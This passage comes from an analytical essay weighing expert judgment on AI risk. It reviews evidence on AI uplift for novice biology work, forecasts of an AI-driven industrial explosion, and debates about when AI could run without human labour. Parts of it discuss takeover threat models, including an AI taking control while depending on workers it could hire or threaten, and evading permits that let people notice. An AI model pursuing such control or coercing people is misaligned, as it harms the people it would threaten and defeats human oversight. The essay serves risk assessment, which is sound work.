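| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Finding the cause of a failure that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that beginners face a real barrier because they lack judgment that takes years to develop. But they argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills, which many people have. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022, and some 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a competition to engineer living systems.

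Most of those people had teachers, so the numbers show how fast beginners learn with help but are weaker evidence about someone working alone. The claim that basic skills are enough for misuse is harder to check, because it has to be tested in a lab and publishing the evidence would help attackers. Readers therefore have to trust an organization that has lab experience but also depends on people taking this danger seriously.

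In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) also think that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed the complex chemistry needed to build a bomb. His success shows that a determined person can learn demanding practical work, but it is a single case, and chemicals are more predictable than living cells.

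### A virology test and the forecasts about it

Until 2025, most evidence about AI and biology came from written tests. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. To answer a question correctly, a person or AI model has to pick out every true statement from a list. Virologists had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI and their colleagues. In early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of them on questions in their own specialties, according to a post for METR by one of the researchers who later ran the laboratory trial.

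For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, whether by accident or on purpose. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a virology test. Most participants thought AI would not do this until after 2030, but o3 already had when the institute and SecureBio tested it in April 2025.

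The experts were wrong by at least five years, but their error was about AI's capabilities. They were about as well qualified on the biology as a panel can be, since over half had worked in both biosecurity and the laboratory.

A conditional forecast shouldn't automatically become a current estimate once its condition is met, so the annual risk isn't necessarily 1.5% now that AI has passed the test. When the institute surveyed another panel later in 2025, after this happened, the median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%. That panel also counted outbreaks that did a trillion dollars of damage, which should have made its estimate slightly higher, if anything. The two panels may simply have differed, or the first may have imagined that such an AI would visibly change biology, while the second had seen little change after AI passed the test.

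In the first study, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI let half of all non-experts build a certain living virus. With strong safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, that estimate fell back to 0.4%. So even in that scenario, the experts thought obstacles other than skill could prevent most of the added risk.

Novices also do far better on such tests with AI. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), people with little biology experience had up to 13 hours for problems that could be solved at a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who lacked AI on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. But the AI models often did better alone than with a novice, which suggests that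 the novices did not use them as well as they could have.

### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a nonprofit research group, tested whether this advantage carries over to physical work. In summer 2025 it recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use only the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Both had eight weeks of four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory, with no teacher and no written procedures. Scientists judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

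The study had five tasks, three of which made up the core work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants worked only with low-risk materials. The results below come from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). A ratio above 1 means the group with AI did better, and the interval gives the range of ratios that fit the data reasonably well.

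| Task | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA (extra) | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

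Four people with AI and five without it finished the core tasks, so the headline result depends on very few people. Every interval in the table includes 1, so none of the differences is statistically significant. The trial was also too small to detect a moderate effect reliably. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

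There are signs of a small benefit. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it, and those with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. A statistical model combining all five tasks estimated that AI multiplies a novice's success rate on a typical task by 1.4 (interval 0.74 to 2.62). The team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less trust than the planned comparison. The estimate still makes a very large effect unlikely, at least for the models of mid-2025.

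The result for growing cells fits poorly with the sceptics' view. Hong and colleagues had expected this task to be hard because it relies on sterile technique and recognising healthy cells, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. Yet more than half of the novices managed it without a mentor or AI. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, so video may easily convey some tacit knowledge that is hard to put into words.

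AI seems to have helped more with growing cells than with assembling DNA, even though assembling DNA depends more on choosing the right design on a computer. The epidemiologist Jetelina thinks AI mainly lowers the barrier to knowledge, so she would presumably have expected the opposite.

The core tasks also give an example of the multiple-stage fallacy. If success at each task had been independent, about 2% of the group with AI and 1% of the other group would have finished all three, but 5.2% and 6.6% did. This is partly because people had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce a virus, but the same people also tended to do well throughout. A test of non-verbal reasoning predicted who would succeed at growing cells, while prior biology experience, which varied little among the participants, did not.

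Unlike the participants, a real attacker would have to find a laboratory, obtain materials and join the separate tasks into one project. But an attacker could also ask others for help, study at home and continue after eight weeks, which the participants couldn't do. The models' safety filters were off, so participants got more help than an ordinary user would.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* lists Vogel among the trial's advisers, along with people from biosecurity organizations. One of the funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies, which might welcome a reassuring result. The team had registered its main measure in advance, which made it harder to adjust the analysis to suit a sponsor.

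### Who predicted the result

Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of novices would finish the core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median answers in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

| Forecast or result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
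| Virologists | 40% | 30% |
| Superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| All forecasters | 27% | 12% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. In its planning, Active Site had assumed 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without it, so the people who designed the tasks also greatly overestimated the novices.

The virologists were the least doubtful group, although doubt usually comes from insiders. They expected almost a third of novices to succeed without AI, more than four times the actual share. They may have been thinking of students they had trained, who could ask someone for help when a culture died. Skilled people also tend to forget how many small things they once had to learn. Neither explanation has been tested, but both are reasons to ask a virologist whether an estimate for beginners assumes they have a teacher.

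Parry and colleagues call the ranking of the three groups robust, but that is too strong a word for the results in their footnotes. None of their four comparisons between groups reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, with p-values ranging from 0.065 to 0.727. When they repeatedly drew random samples from the forecasters, the order stayed the same in more than 75% of the samples, so it may have changed in almost a quarter of them.

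The researchers' list of the 15 most accurate forecasters is somewhat better evidence. It contains ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. If accuracy were unrelated to profession, the chance of a list without a virologist would be about 1.5%. But the researchers call the cut-off arbitrary, and everyone was forecasting the same trial, so the virologists could have come first with the same knowledge if the tasks had been easier.

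The ranking also depends on the measure of accuracy. The virologists' median forecasts imply that AI would raise the success rate by a third, from 30% to 40%, while the superforecasters' imply that AI would double it. The trial's combined estimate for a typical task was a 1.4-fold increase. The virologists badly misjudged how many novices would succeed, but their forecast of how much AI would help was at least as good as the superforecasters'.

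After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This seems a reasonable response to one small trial of one part of one pathway. In the first survey, the middle half of the estimates had ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200, and people who had predicted the trial well estimated the risk much as everyone else did.

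The forecasters also considered a future trial in which 25% of novices succeed with AI and 5% without it. That fivefold increase would roughly double their estimate of the outbreak risk, to 0.7%, so they evidently thought most of the obstacles were outside what the trial would test.

### Bad advice or unskilled hands

Some people said the trial confirmed the importance of tacit knowledge, and others said the models of 2025 had simply not been good enough. In November 2026, SecureBio and RAND published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), which helps to separate the two explanations. It examines the participants' conversations with AI and their laboratory notebooks for the DNA task.

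Of the 77 people with AI, 60 got as far as requesting materials. According to their notebooks, only 29 of the 60 made their last attempt with a plan that could have worked, so the other 31 would have failed however good their lab skills were. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 requests as correct, but many of those 56 people had asked for several options, only some of which were right. Because only 12 people succeeded, that count made it look as if nearly everyone had known what to do and had failed at the bench.

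Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded. If the other 31 had also had one and done equally well, about 25 people would have succeeded instead of 12, and more than half would still have failed. That estimate is probably too generous, because people who found the right plan may also have been better at lab work. The group is also small, so the true success rate could easily be 30% or 50%.

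Both sides were therefore partly right. Many of the plans failed because the models frequently gave incorrect advice and the novices didn't notice, as one would expect from Ouagrham-Gormley's argument. But developers can correct a model's tendency to give wrong advice, so part of what looked like a physical obstacle was a limitation of the models of mid-2025.

Researchers at SecureBio and RAND report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They conclude that a new trial could find more uplift. SecureBio has argued for this view before, and Mak is also an author of its essay on tacit knowledge. Still, anyone with access to the notebooks can check the count of 29.

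The panel that forecast the original trial expected that if the trial were repeated, 7% of novices with AI would finish the core tasks in 2026 and 11% in 2030. It made these forecasts before the reanalysis. If better advice alone could nearly double the number of people who assemble the DNA correctly, 7% may be too low, although most novices would still fail at least one of the other core tasks.

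### Newer models and trained biologists

The trial tested models that are now about a year and a half old. More recent evidence mostly concerns planning and advice. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked them what to do next. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the grading criteria on average, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next experiment.

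Choosing the next experiment is close to the judgment that Jia and colleagues say takes years to learn. The low scores suggest that AI doesn't yet show this judgment reliably. But models often showed that they had the relevant knowledge after a one-sentence hint, so the gap may be easier to close than the scores suggest. The grading also measures agreement with one laboratory's decisions, and another competent scientist might have chosen differently. The test comes from Gamow Labs, a company that wants to improve AI agents at this kind of work.

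In Anthropic's tests of biologists with doctorates, those who used its Mythos and Opus models worked much faster and wrote better plans for complex virology experiments than those with only the internet, according to *Bio hazards*. In the 2026 test of Mythos Preview, the average score was 0.64 with the model and 0.37 without it. Yet every plan contained at least one critical error that would have made a real experiment fail. Anthropic's evaluators also found that the models were overconfident about implausible ideas.

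The tests assessed written plans, and the Active Site trial showed how misleading results on paper can be. But a trained biologist might notice and fix an error while doing the work, which few novices could do. The tests can't show how often that would happen. No large published trial appears to have measured how much AI helps trained people in the lab.

### How much weight the biologists' judgments deserve

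The sceptics' claim that beginners rarely complete a long laboratory project by themselves now has experimental support. About 94% of the novices failed to finish the core tasks, with or without AI, even though they didn't have to find their own laboratory or materials. A scenario in which an untrained person does everything alone with a 2025 model should therefore get a low probability. The broader claim that AI can't supply the missing knowledge has much less support, because many of the failures came from wrong advice on questions that newer models answer correctly.

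The trial also supported Jia and colleagues' claim that people can learn basic skills in weeks, since most novices learned to measure liquids and grow cells. But it couldn't test their further claim that such skills are enough to do serious harm. It also had no bearing on Wilke's trade-off between deadliness and contagiousness, or on whether a pathogen could kill nearly everyone, which RAND's extinction study left open. Biologists are still the best source on those questions. Virologists forecast the trial poorly and the experts forecast AI poorly, but neither is a good reason to discount what biologists say about viruses.

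The trial is least informative about attackers who already have training, such as the mid-tier actors Moulange worries about. Suppose a project has three steps and AI doubles the chance of success at the second, from 20% to 40%. A novice with a 50% chance at the first step and a 20% chance at the third would go from a 2% to a 4% chance of completing the project. A trained person with a 95% chance at both of those steps would go from 18% to 36%. The same help raises the trained person's chance by 18 percentage points and the novice's by two.

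AI would add almost nothing for a trained person who could already do all three steps, as may have been true of the poxvirus specialists who made horsepox. The danger from uplift is greatest among people held back by one or two gaps that AI can fill. There are far fewer of them than novices, so fewer will want to cause harm. But past attackers have included trained people. The FBI attributed the 2001 letter attacks in the United States, which killed five people, to a scientist at an Army research laboratory.

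A trial with trained biologists would be harder to run than Active Site's, because biologists are harder to recruit than novices and their skills vary more. One solution would be to compare each biologist's work with and without AI on similar harmless tasks. Until someone runs such a trial, a virologist's opinion of what a colleague could do with AI is probably better evidence than the failure of 144 novices.

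## Manufacturing and logistics: how fast AI could build and supply things

An AI system that can coach a biologist through an experiment could also coach a welder or a crane driver. Some forecasters think this would start an *industrial explosion*, in which AI directs people, and later robots, to build more factories, robots and power stations faster and faster until industry no longer needs human labour. Scenarios in which AI kills everyone depend on something like this, because the last of RAND's four requirements was the ability to carry on without human maintainers. People who run factories and supply lines tend to doubt the industrial explosion, and most of their objections are about how fast it could happen.

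### The argument for an industrial explosion

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect people to do the physical work at first, with AI telling them how. Workers might carry phones with cameras so that an AI system could watch and advise them. They estimate that directing workers better would double output, running companies better would triple it, and moving office workers into manual jobs would double it again, an increase of about tenfold in total. A production engineer would probably object to multiplying these gains, because an assembly line moves at the pace of its slowest station. Faster workers at the other stations add nothing, and the extra workers would need machines and materials too.

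In the next stage, robots take over the physical work, including making more robots. The number of robots in the world's factories most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar think it could double in about a year once AI controls robots as well as people control their bodies. Their first estimate is based on American manufacturers, which each year produce goods worth about half as much as their buildings and equipment, so they could reproduce these in about two years, or less with better management. Their second estimate assumes a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year by working day and night. It would pay for itself in five months, but having to build factories too raises the estimate to about a year. The doubts about molecular assemblers apply only to the last stage, in which tiny machines build things atom by atom.

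The authors call this a rough research note, and it isn't quite consistent, since an appendix also puts the first doublings at "a few years". *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reaches a similar figure from better data. Binder uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the electricity and ore that go into aluminium. He replaces the workers with robots and computer chips, then calculates the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together if they put their whole output into expansion. In his longer series, *The AI industrial explosion part 1* (2026) gives a growth rate of 0.79 a year for factories running as they would in a national emergency, which means doubling every 10 or 11 months (ln 2 ÷ 0.79 ≈ 0.88 years). Construction delays lengthen the doubling time, but it stays under two years. In *The AI industrial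 explosion part 3*, he allows for production methods better suited to fast growth and gets four to eight months.

These figures all assume that AI can already do the work. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence of how likely it is. That seems right. Binder claims that factories like today's could copy themselves in about a year if they never had to wait for workers. He also claims that an AI system able to do every job people do at a computer could operate robots too, but his tables provide no evidence for this second claim.

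### Thirteen doublings

Fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots had been built by early 2025. Growing from 100,000 to a billion is a ten-thousandfold increase, which requires about 13 doublings. How long that takes depends entirely on the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Years from 100,000 robots to one billion | Where the doubling time comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 80 | The last doubling of factory robots |
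| 2 years | 27 | Binder's economy without fossil fuels, at today's costs |
| 1 year | 13 | Davidson and Hadshar; Binder's main estimate |
| 6 months | 7 | The middle of Binder's faster estimate |
| 3 months | Just over 3 | A rate well above any of these estimates |

The doubling time may also shrink, because things get cheaper as companies make more of them. Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings. If it doubles after every three, and the first three take a year each, the next three take a year and a half in total, and all 13 take less than six years. If the first three take two years each, all 13 take a little over 11 years. So an insider who knows only how fast the first new factories could open can still change the whole forecast a great deal.

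In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd roughly estimates the savings by assuming that a humanoid costs about $100,000 today and becomes 20% cheaper with each doubling of production. After six doublings it would cost about $26,000, close to the $30,000 in Binder's calculation.

Practitioners' objections are much more useful in a forecast when they include a time and the reason for it, as in "We could not open a second plant in less than two years, because the presses take 18 months to arrive." An objection like "Robots will never replace my crew" is hard to use, but most objections can be restated in the more useful form.

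### Dexterity

Rodney Brooks has built robots for decades and co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. In September 2025 he argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that companies are training humanoids on the wrong data. Tesla and Figure, another robot maker, rely mainly on videos of people using their hands, but a video doesn't record what the hands feel. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. In one experiment, a woman picked a match out of a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetized, she fumbled and took four times as long, though she could see just as well.

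Brooks argues that touch differs from language and vision, which AI learned from large amounts of data. Engineers had already spent many years working out how to record and transmit speech and pictures so that a person far away could understand them. Learning systems started from those recordings, and nobody has developed anything similar for touch. He thinks the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. His company sells wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids for investors' money, so he has an interest in the question, but anyone can check his argument about touch.

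The best reply is that an automated industry doesn't need human hands. Binder points out that amputees have farmed and welded with split hooks, which have two rigid, cable-operated fingers and no sense of touch. Operators have also used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s. Factory work requires dexterity today because engineers designed factories for people. A power drill, for example, needs a trigger only if a person has to hold it, and it can instead be bolted to a robot arm.

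This reply doesn't rebut much of Brooks's argument, because he was criticizing the plan to put humanoids into existing jobs without changing the jobs. When a reader mentioned a woman who was born without a sense of touch and works as a law clerk, Brooks answered that people with such disabilities can't do factory jobs "without restructuring them". He also expects many specialized robots within 15 years. So he and Binder could both be right. If so, dexterity affects the doubling time mainly because thousands of production processes would have to be redesigned. A tooling engineer could estimate that work better than either of them.

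### Robots in late 2026

In November 2026 Google DeepMind released a robot-control model that Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls its most capable yet. In a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, Apptronik humanoids using the model picked metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed, with 96% success. Google DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts it counted, how long the job took or whether the robots kept up with the line, according to a Chinese news report, *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026).

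If the remaining 4% means one bracket in 25, a robot that handles 1,000 brackets a shift makes 40 mistakes. A worker has to fix each one, and small stoppages like these held up Tesla's Model 3 line. But the robot's AI model has improved quickly at contact-heavy tasks. According to another Chinese report, 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), the success rate rose from 0% with the earlier model to 93% for closing a toolbox lid, from 29% to 75% for taking down a hanging cup, and from 0% to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

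Robot hands are also improving. Google DeepMind says in The Robot Report's *Google DeepMind says Gemini Robotics 2 enables full body control* (2026) that the previous version could already control a five-fingered hand with 22 independent movements. Brooks objects that no such hand has been strong and durable enough for industrial work, and a demonstration can't settle that. The Mercedes trial doesn't refute his forecast either, because it was a test and not a profitable deployment. If a car company paid for such robots on ordinary shifts before 2035, and kept paying, that would be good evidence against his forecast.

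Binder notes that general-purpose language models now run robot arms, fly drones and program robot dogs, and that hobbyists have wired them into homemade robots. This gives some support to his view that ability at a computer carries over to physical work. But he says the models mainly provide high-level control, such as deciding what to do next. The fine movements come from separate training on recordings of people operating machines by remote control, and Brooks objects that such recordings contain very little information about touch.

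### Suppliers and tooling

A robot maker that wants to double its output needs its suppliers to double theirs. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) looked for the parts that would run out first. They estimate that companies made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that production had been doubling every six months. They distrust this trend because it started from almost nothing and most buyers wanted the robots for research or publicity. Production of robotic arms, which do useful work in factories, was about 570,000 and took around eight years to double.

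Cameras, batteries and bearings would not limit the production of humanoid robots, because other industries already use them in huge numbers. The scarcest parts are precision gearboxes called reducers, which turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one at each joint. The world makes about three million of one type a year, and a humanoid needs six of them, so current output could supply at most about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if nobody else bought any. That is about 30 times the number of humanoids made in 2025. Reducers are easier to make than computer chips, since they need precision in micrometres, not nanometres, and no clean rooms. Denain and Rivière think reducer manufacturers could expand output 10 to 30 times by 2030 if demand soared.

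Their estimate for humanoid robots assumes that the robots suddenly become very useful at the end of 2027. Companies could then clearly make 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. Making ten million a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. A new factory takes 6 to 9 months to build in China when everyone hurries, and two years or more in most Western countries. Refitting an old car plant can take 6 to 10 months.

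These figures assume that people manage the expansion and that robots don't yet help much to build robots. Forecasters of an industrial explosion would expect both to change. But the early doublings will depend on ordinary suppliers, because robots can't do most of the building until there are a few million of them.

### Chip making

Chip production is the hardest supply problem to solve with money. If a chip goes through 1,000 processing steps and each has a 99.9% chance of leaving it undamaged, only 37% of the chips will work. If the chance is 99.99% per step, 90% will work. The skill of running a chip plant lies largely in raising the share of working chips in this way, and much of that skill is tacit knowledge about particular machines.

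In the debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, technology journalist Timothy B. Lee asks what would happen if everyone in the chip industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained. He thinks it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart the plants. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster at METR, replies that companies will train AI systems on this work before any such disappearance because it's so profitable, and that more capable systems will learn quickly by trial and error. But a chip takes months to pass through a plant, so even a very fast learner has to wait to find out whether a change to an early step worked, unless measurements along the way reveal it.

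In the comments under *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, one reader suspected that the most advanced chips would be the main bottleneck, perhaps by the fourth doubling if not the first. Binder answered that chip making is only a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, but he admitted that his tables might hide the problem inside a larger sector. The small share is weak reassurance, because a part that accounts for 1% of a robot's price can still stop production if nobody can make more of it. Input-output tables show how much of each thing an industry uses, but not how long it takes to train the people or build the machines that make it. Another commenter gave the best answer, suggesting that industry could quickly expand production of older, simpler chips. Chip designers would be the people to ask how well robots would work with those.

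### Maintenance, power and permits

Robots that build robots also have to replace the ones that break. Suppose they could double their number in a year if none wore out. If each robot lasts five years on average, doubling takes about 1.4 years, because some of the new robots only replace old ones. If each lasts two years, doubling takes 3.6 years. If they last less than about 17 months, their number falls.

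Binder's calculation already includes wear, at rates measured for existing American buildings and equipment. Running machines harder would wear them out sooner, but he finds that this lowers annual growth by only 2.5 to 9 percentage points. However, his rates come from factories where human crews do the repairs, and from machines that are mostly sturdier than a humanoid robot. Lee gives the example of a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow grinds down. A maintenance engineer could ask robot makers for the average time between failures, which is one of the most useful numbers for improving the forecast.

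Electricity supply would grow more slowly than the number of robots at first, because power stations and grids are already large and expensive. Binder estimates that generation would take about four years to double and two more to double again. In his model each robot uses a kilowatt, so a billion robots would draw 1,000 gigawatts, roughly a quarter of the world's present average electricity supply, not including the factories and data centres. A shortage of electricity therefore probably wouldn't stop the first ten million robots but could well delay the first billion.

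Permits and local opposition can add years to a power line or a mine. Binder replies that if one state or country refuses a project, its neighbours will accept it, and that governments that fear falling behind a rival will relax their rules. This is plausible for robot factories, which can go almost anywhere, but less so for a copper mine. An AI system that already governs can ignore permits, but one that still depends on people's cooperation has to apply for them, and each application gives someone the chance to notice what is going on and refuse.

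### Whether slow adoption adds a delay or stretches every doubling

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will take decades to change the economy, even if the technology improves quickly, because the pace is limited by how fast people and organizations can change the way they work. Their main historical example is electric power. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came about 40 years after the first power stations, once owners had rearranged their factories around many small motors and retrained the workers.

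Robots have followed this pattern so far. Lee visited a university campus where small wheeled robots were delivering lunches, and wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. Six years later the company behind them was much bigger, but the robots still weren't everywhere. Repairs, reliability and thin profits had probably slowed their spread, and Lee doesn't think a technical breakthrough was missing.

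Binder answers that slow adoption delays the explosion but can't prevent it. He adds that a delay of a few years hardly matters when nobody knows whether sufficiently capable AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He also expects AI workers to spread more like skilled immigrants than like new machines, since an employer can give them a job without rebuilding the workplace.

Slow adoption causes a much longer delay if it happens at every step than if it happens once. If it adds five years before a series of one-year doublings, reaching a billion robots takes 18 years instead of 13. If it stretches each doubling to three years, it takes 40. Binder treats slow adoption as a single delay, but Narayanan and Kapoor's example suggests that it happens again in every industry that has to reorganize. Their argument is strongest for existing companies with workers, customers and old buildings. It is weaker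 for a new robot factory on an empty site, and weaker still for a government arming against a rival. The comparison with immigrants also conflicts with Binder's reply on dexterity, because if employers have to redesign their factories for robots with simple grippers, the robots are not like new employees who can start work immediately.

### Ford's bomber an hour

Complicated industries have expanded rapidly before. In January 1941 Charles Sorensen, Ford's head of production, visited the San Diego factory where Consolidated Aircraft was building the B-24, a four-engined bomber. Consolidated hoped to make about one a day. By his own account, Sorensen went back to his hotel and sketched a plant that would make one an hour. Aircraft makers doubted that a car company could do it. James Kindelberger, who ran North American Aviation, said you can't expect a blacksmith to learn to make watches overnight.

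Ford started building the plant at Willow Run, near Detroit, that spring. By the end of 1942, almost two years after the sketch, it had finished 56 bombers, fewer than the promised rate would have produced in a week. Ford shaped the parts with hard steel dies, as it did for cars. The dies were accurate and lasted for enormous production runs, but they were slow to replace, and the Army kept changing the bomber's design. The plant was also in farmland with too little housing nearby, and most of the workers had never built an aircraft.

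Willow Run's output rose from about 14 bombers a month in late 1942 to more than 400 a month in spring 1944, or about one per working hour. Output had doubled nearly five times in about a year and a half. The plant built almost 8,700 bombers in all, including about 1,900 shipped as kits for other companies to assemble.

The aircraft makers correctly expected Ford to fall behind schedule, but they underestimated the production rate it would eventually reach. They knew that frequent design changes and the time needed to train new workers would cause delays, but they knew less about how fast a car company can build bombers once the design stops changing. A similar mistake is likely with robots, because the first two years of an expansion might look like a failure and be a poor guide to the fourth.

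But Willow Run did not reproduce itself, because it relied on about 40,000 workers and on tools and engines from a large existing industrial economy. Whole industries also grew more slowly than this one plant. According to Denain and Rivière, wartime demand raised the growth of American fighter production from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold a year, a doubling about every eight months. The synthetic rubber industry took four years to build up from almost nothing, even with huge government spending. A reader of *How quickly could robots scale up*, a repost of Todd's essay, made a rough comparison with all American combat aircraft, whose output seems to have grown about tenfold in the first year or two and then doubled about once a year. The slowdown makes sense, because a country can convert its car factories to war production only once.

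### What an AI system needs delivered

Supply planners, unlike factory planners, ask what has to arrive, how often, and what stops if it doesn't. A data centre needs uninterrupted electricity, cooling, network connections and a steady flow of spare parts. The power stations need crews and either fuel or replacement solar panels. The chips need replacing after some years, and the plants that make them depend on very pure materials and on specialized machines whose makers have thousands of suppliers.

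People do some of the work at every point in this chain. Technicians in Taiwan keep the chip plants running through the night. Other workers drive trucks, climb poles to replace fibre-optic cables, or crawl through narrow spaces to connect them. Lee stresses that these jobs are spread across the world. If a mine in Chile supplies a necessary metal and machines can do 99% of the work there, somebody still has to be at the mine to do the other 1%. Binder argues that if people have to do one task in 20, output can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers, because those freed from the other 19 tasks can do the remaining one. This argument holds for economic growth, but the AI would still depend on people.

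A supply officer would start with the item that runs out first. Suppose a data centre has fuel for three days of backup power, spare cooling pumps for six months and chips that will last five years. If the grid fails and deliveries stop, it shuts down after three days. More chips would not help, just as more tanks would not have helped the Russian columns that ran out of fuel. Solar panels and batteries could remove that limit, but then the pumps would run out next. Removing such limits across a whole industry would involve a very large number of separate jobs. Some of them would be noticeable, because few legitimate businesses stockpile ten years of spare parts.

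### When people could be dispensed with

In their debate, Cotra and Lee give forecasts for what Cotra calls self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems and machines that could keep growing in number if every human died. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not arrive within ten years. Lee puts the chance of it arriving within 20 years at less than 10%, expects it in about 50 years, and gives a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

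Neither Cotra nor Lee has run a chip plant or a mine. Cotra studies AI systems, and Lee has reported for years on self-driving cars and delivery robots. Lee says he doesn't know enough about the chip industry to have a strong view on part of the argument. His doubt comes from watching working prototypes take much longer than expected to become reliable and common. That experience is relevant, but all of it comes from slow-moving consumer businesses. Cotra's estimate relies partly on the possibility that a superintelligence will skip ordinary robots and design tiny self-copying machines. A reader who doubts this has reason to choose a somewhat later date than hers. A fair range of dates is wide, and replacing it with either person's median would be a mistake.

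Their disagreement about humanoids is easier to test. Cotra thinks today's robots are limited mainly by their AI, so better AI would make existing bodies useful. Lee thinks the bodies are also too fragile, expensive to repair and clumsy. If robots with much better AI still broke down every few weeks, that would support Lee. Lee says he would move his date earlier if robots became cheap and durable and production kept doubling.

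Full self-sufficiency matters most for extinction. An AI system could take control much earlier, as long as enough people kept working for it, willingly or not. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems. An AI that depended on so many would have to keep a large part of society fed, paid and cooperative, and a strike could cripple it. If it needed only a few thousand, it could hire or threaten them. Cotra suggests that workers without special training could wear cameras and earpieces and do what the AI tells them. Lee thinks this could become technically possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, but he still expects it to need far more than a few thousand people.

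Nobody has a good figure for how many people AI systems depend on. Cotra would like someone to estimate it for every stage from the mine to the data centre, then track how it falls. Plant managers and supply planners could do much of this without forecasting AI. They would need to say how many people their site needs, how long it could run without them, and how much these numbers have changed in the past five years.

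## Military affairs: first strikes, drones and control of weapons

Military officers know what keeps a weapon working. That knowledge is relevant to three claims about AI and war: that AI could let one state destroy a nuclear rival's weapons before the rival can use them, that cheap autonomous weapons could overturn the balance between attackers and defenders, and that an AI could itself gain control of weapons. The war in Ukraine has produced a great deal of evidence about drones, but there is very little evidence about the first and third claims.

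### Whether AI could disarm a nuclear rival

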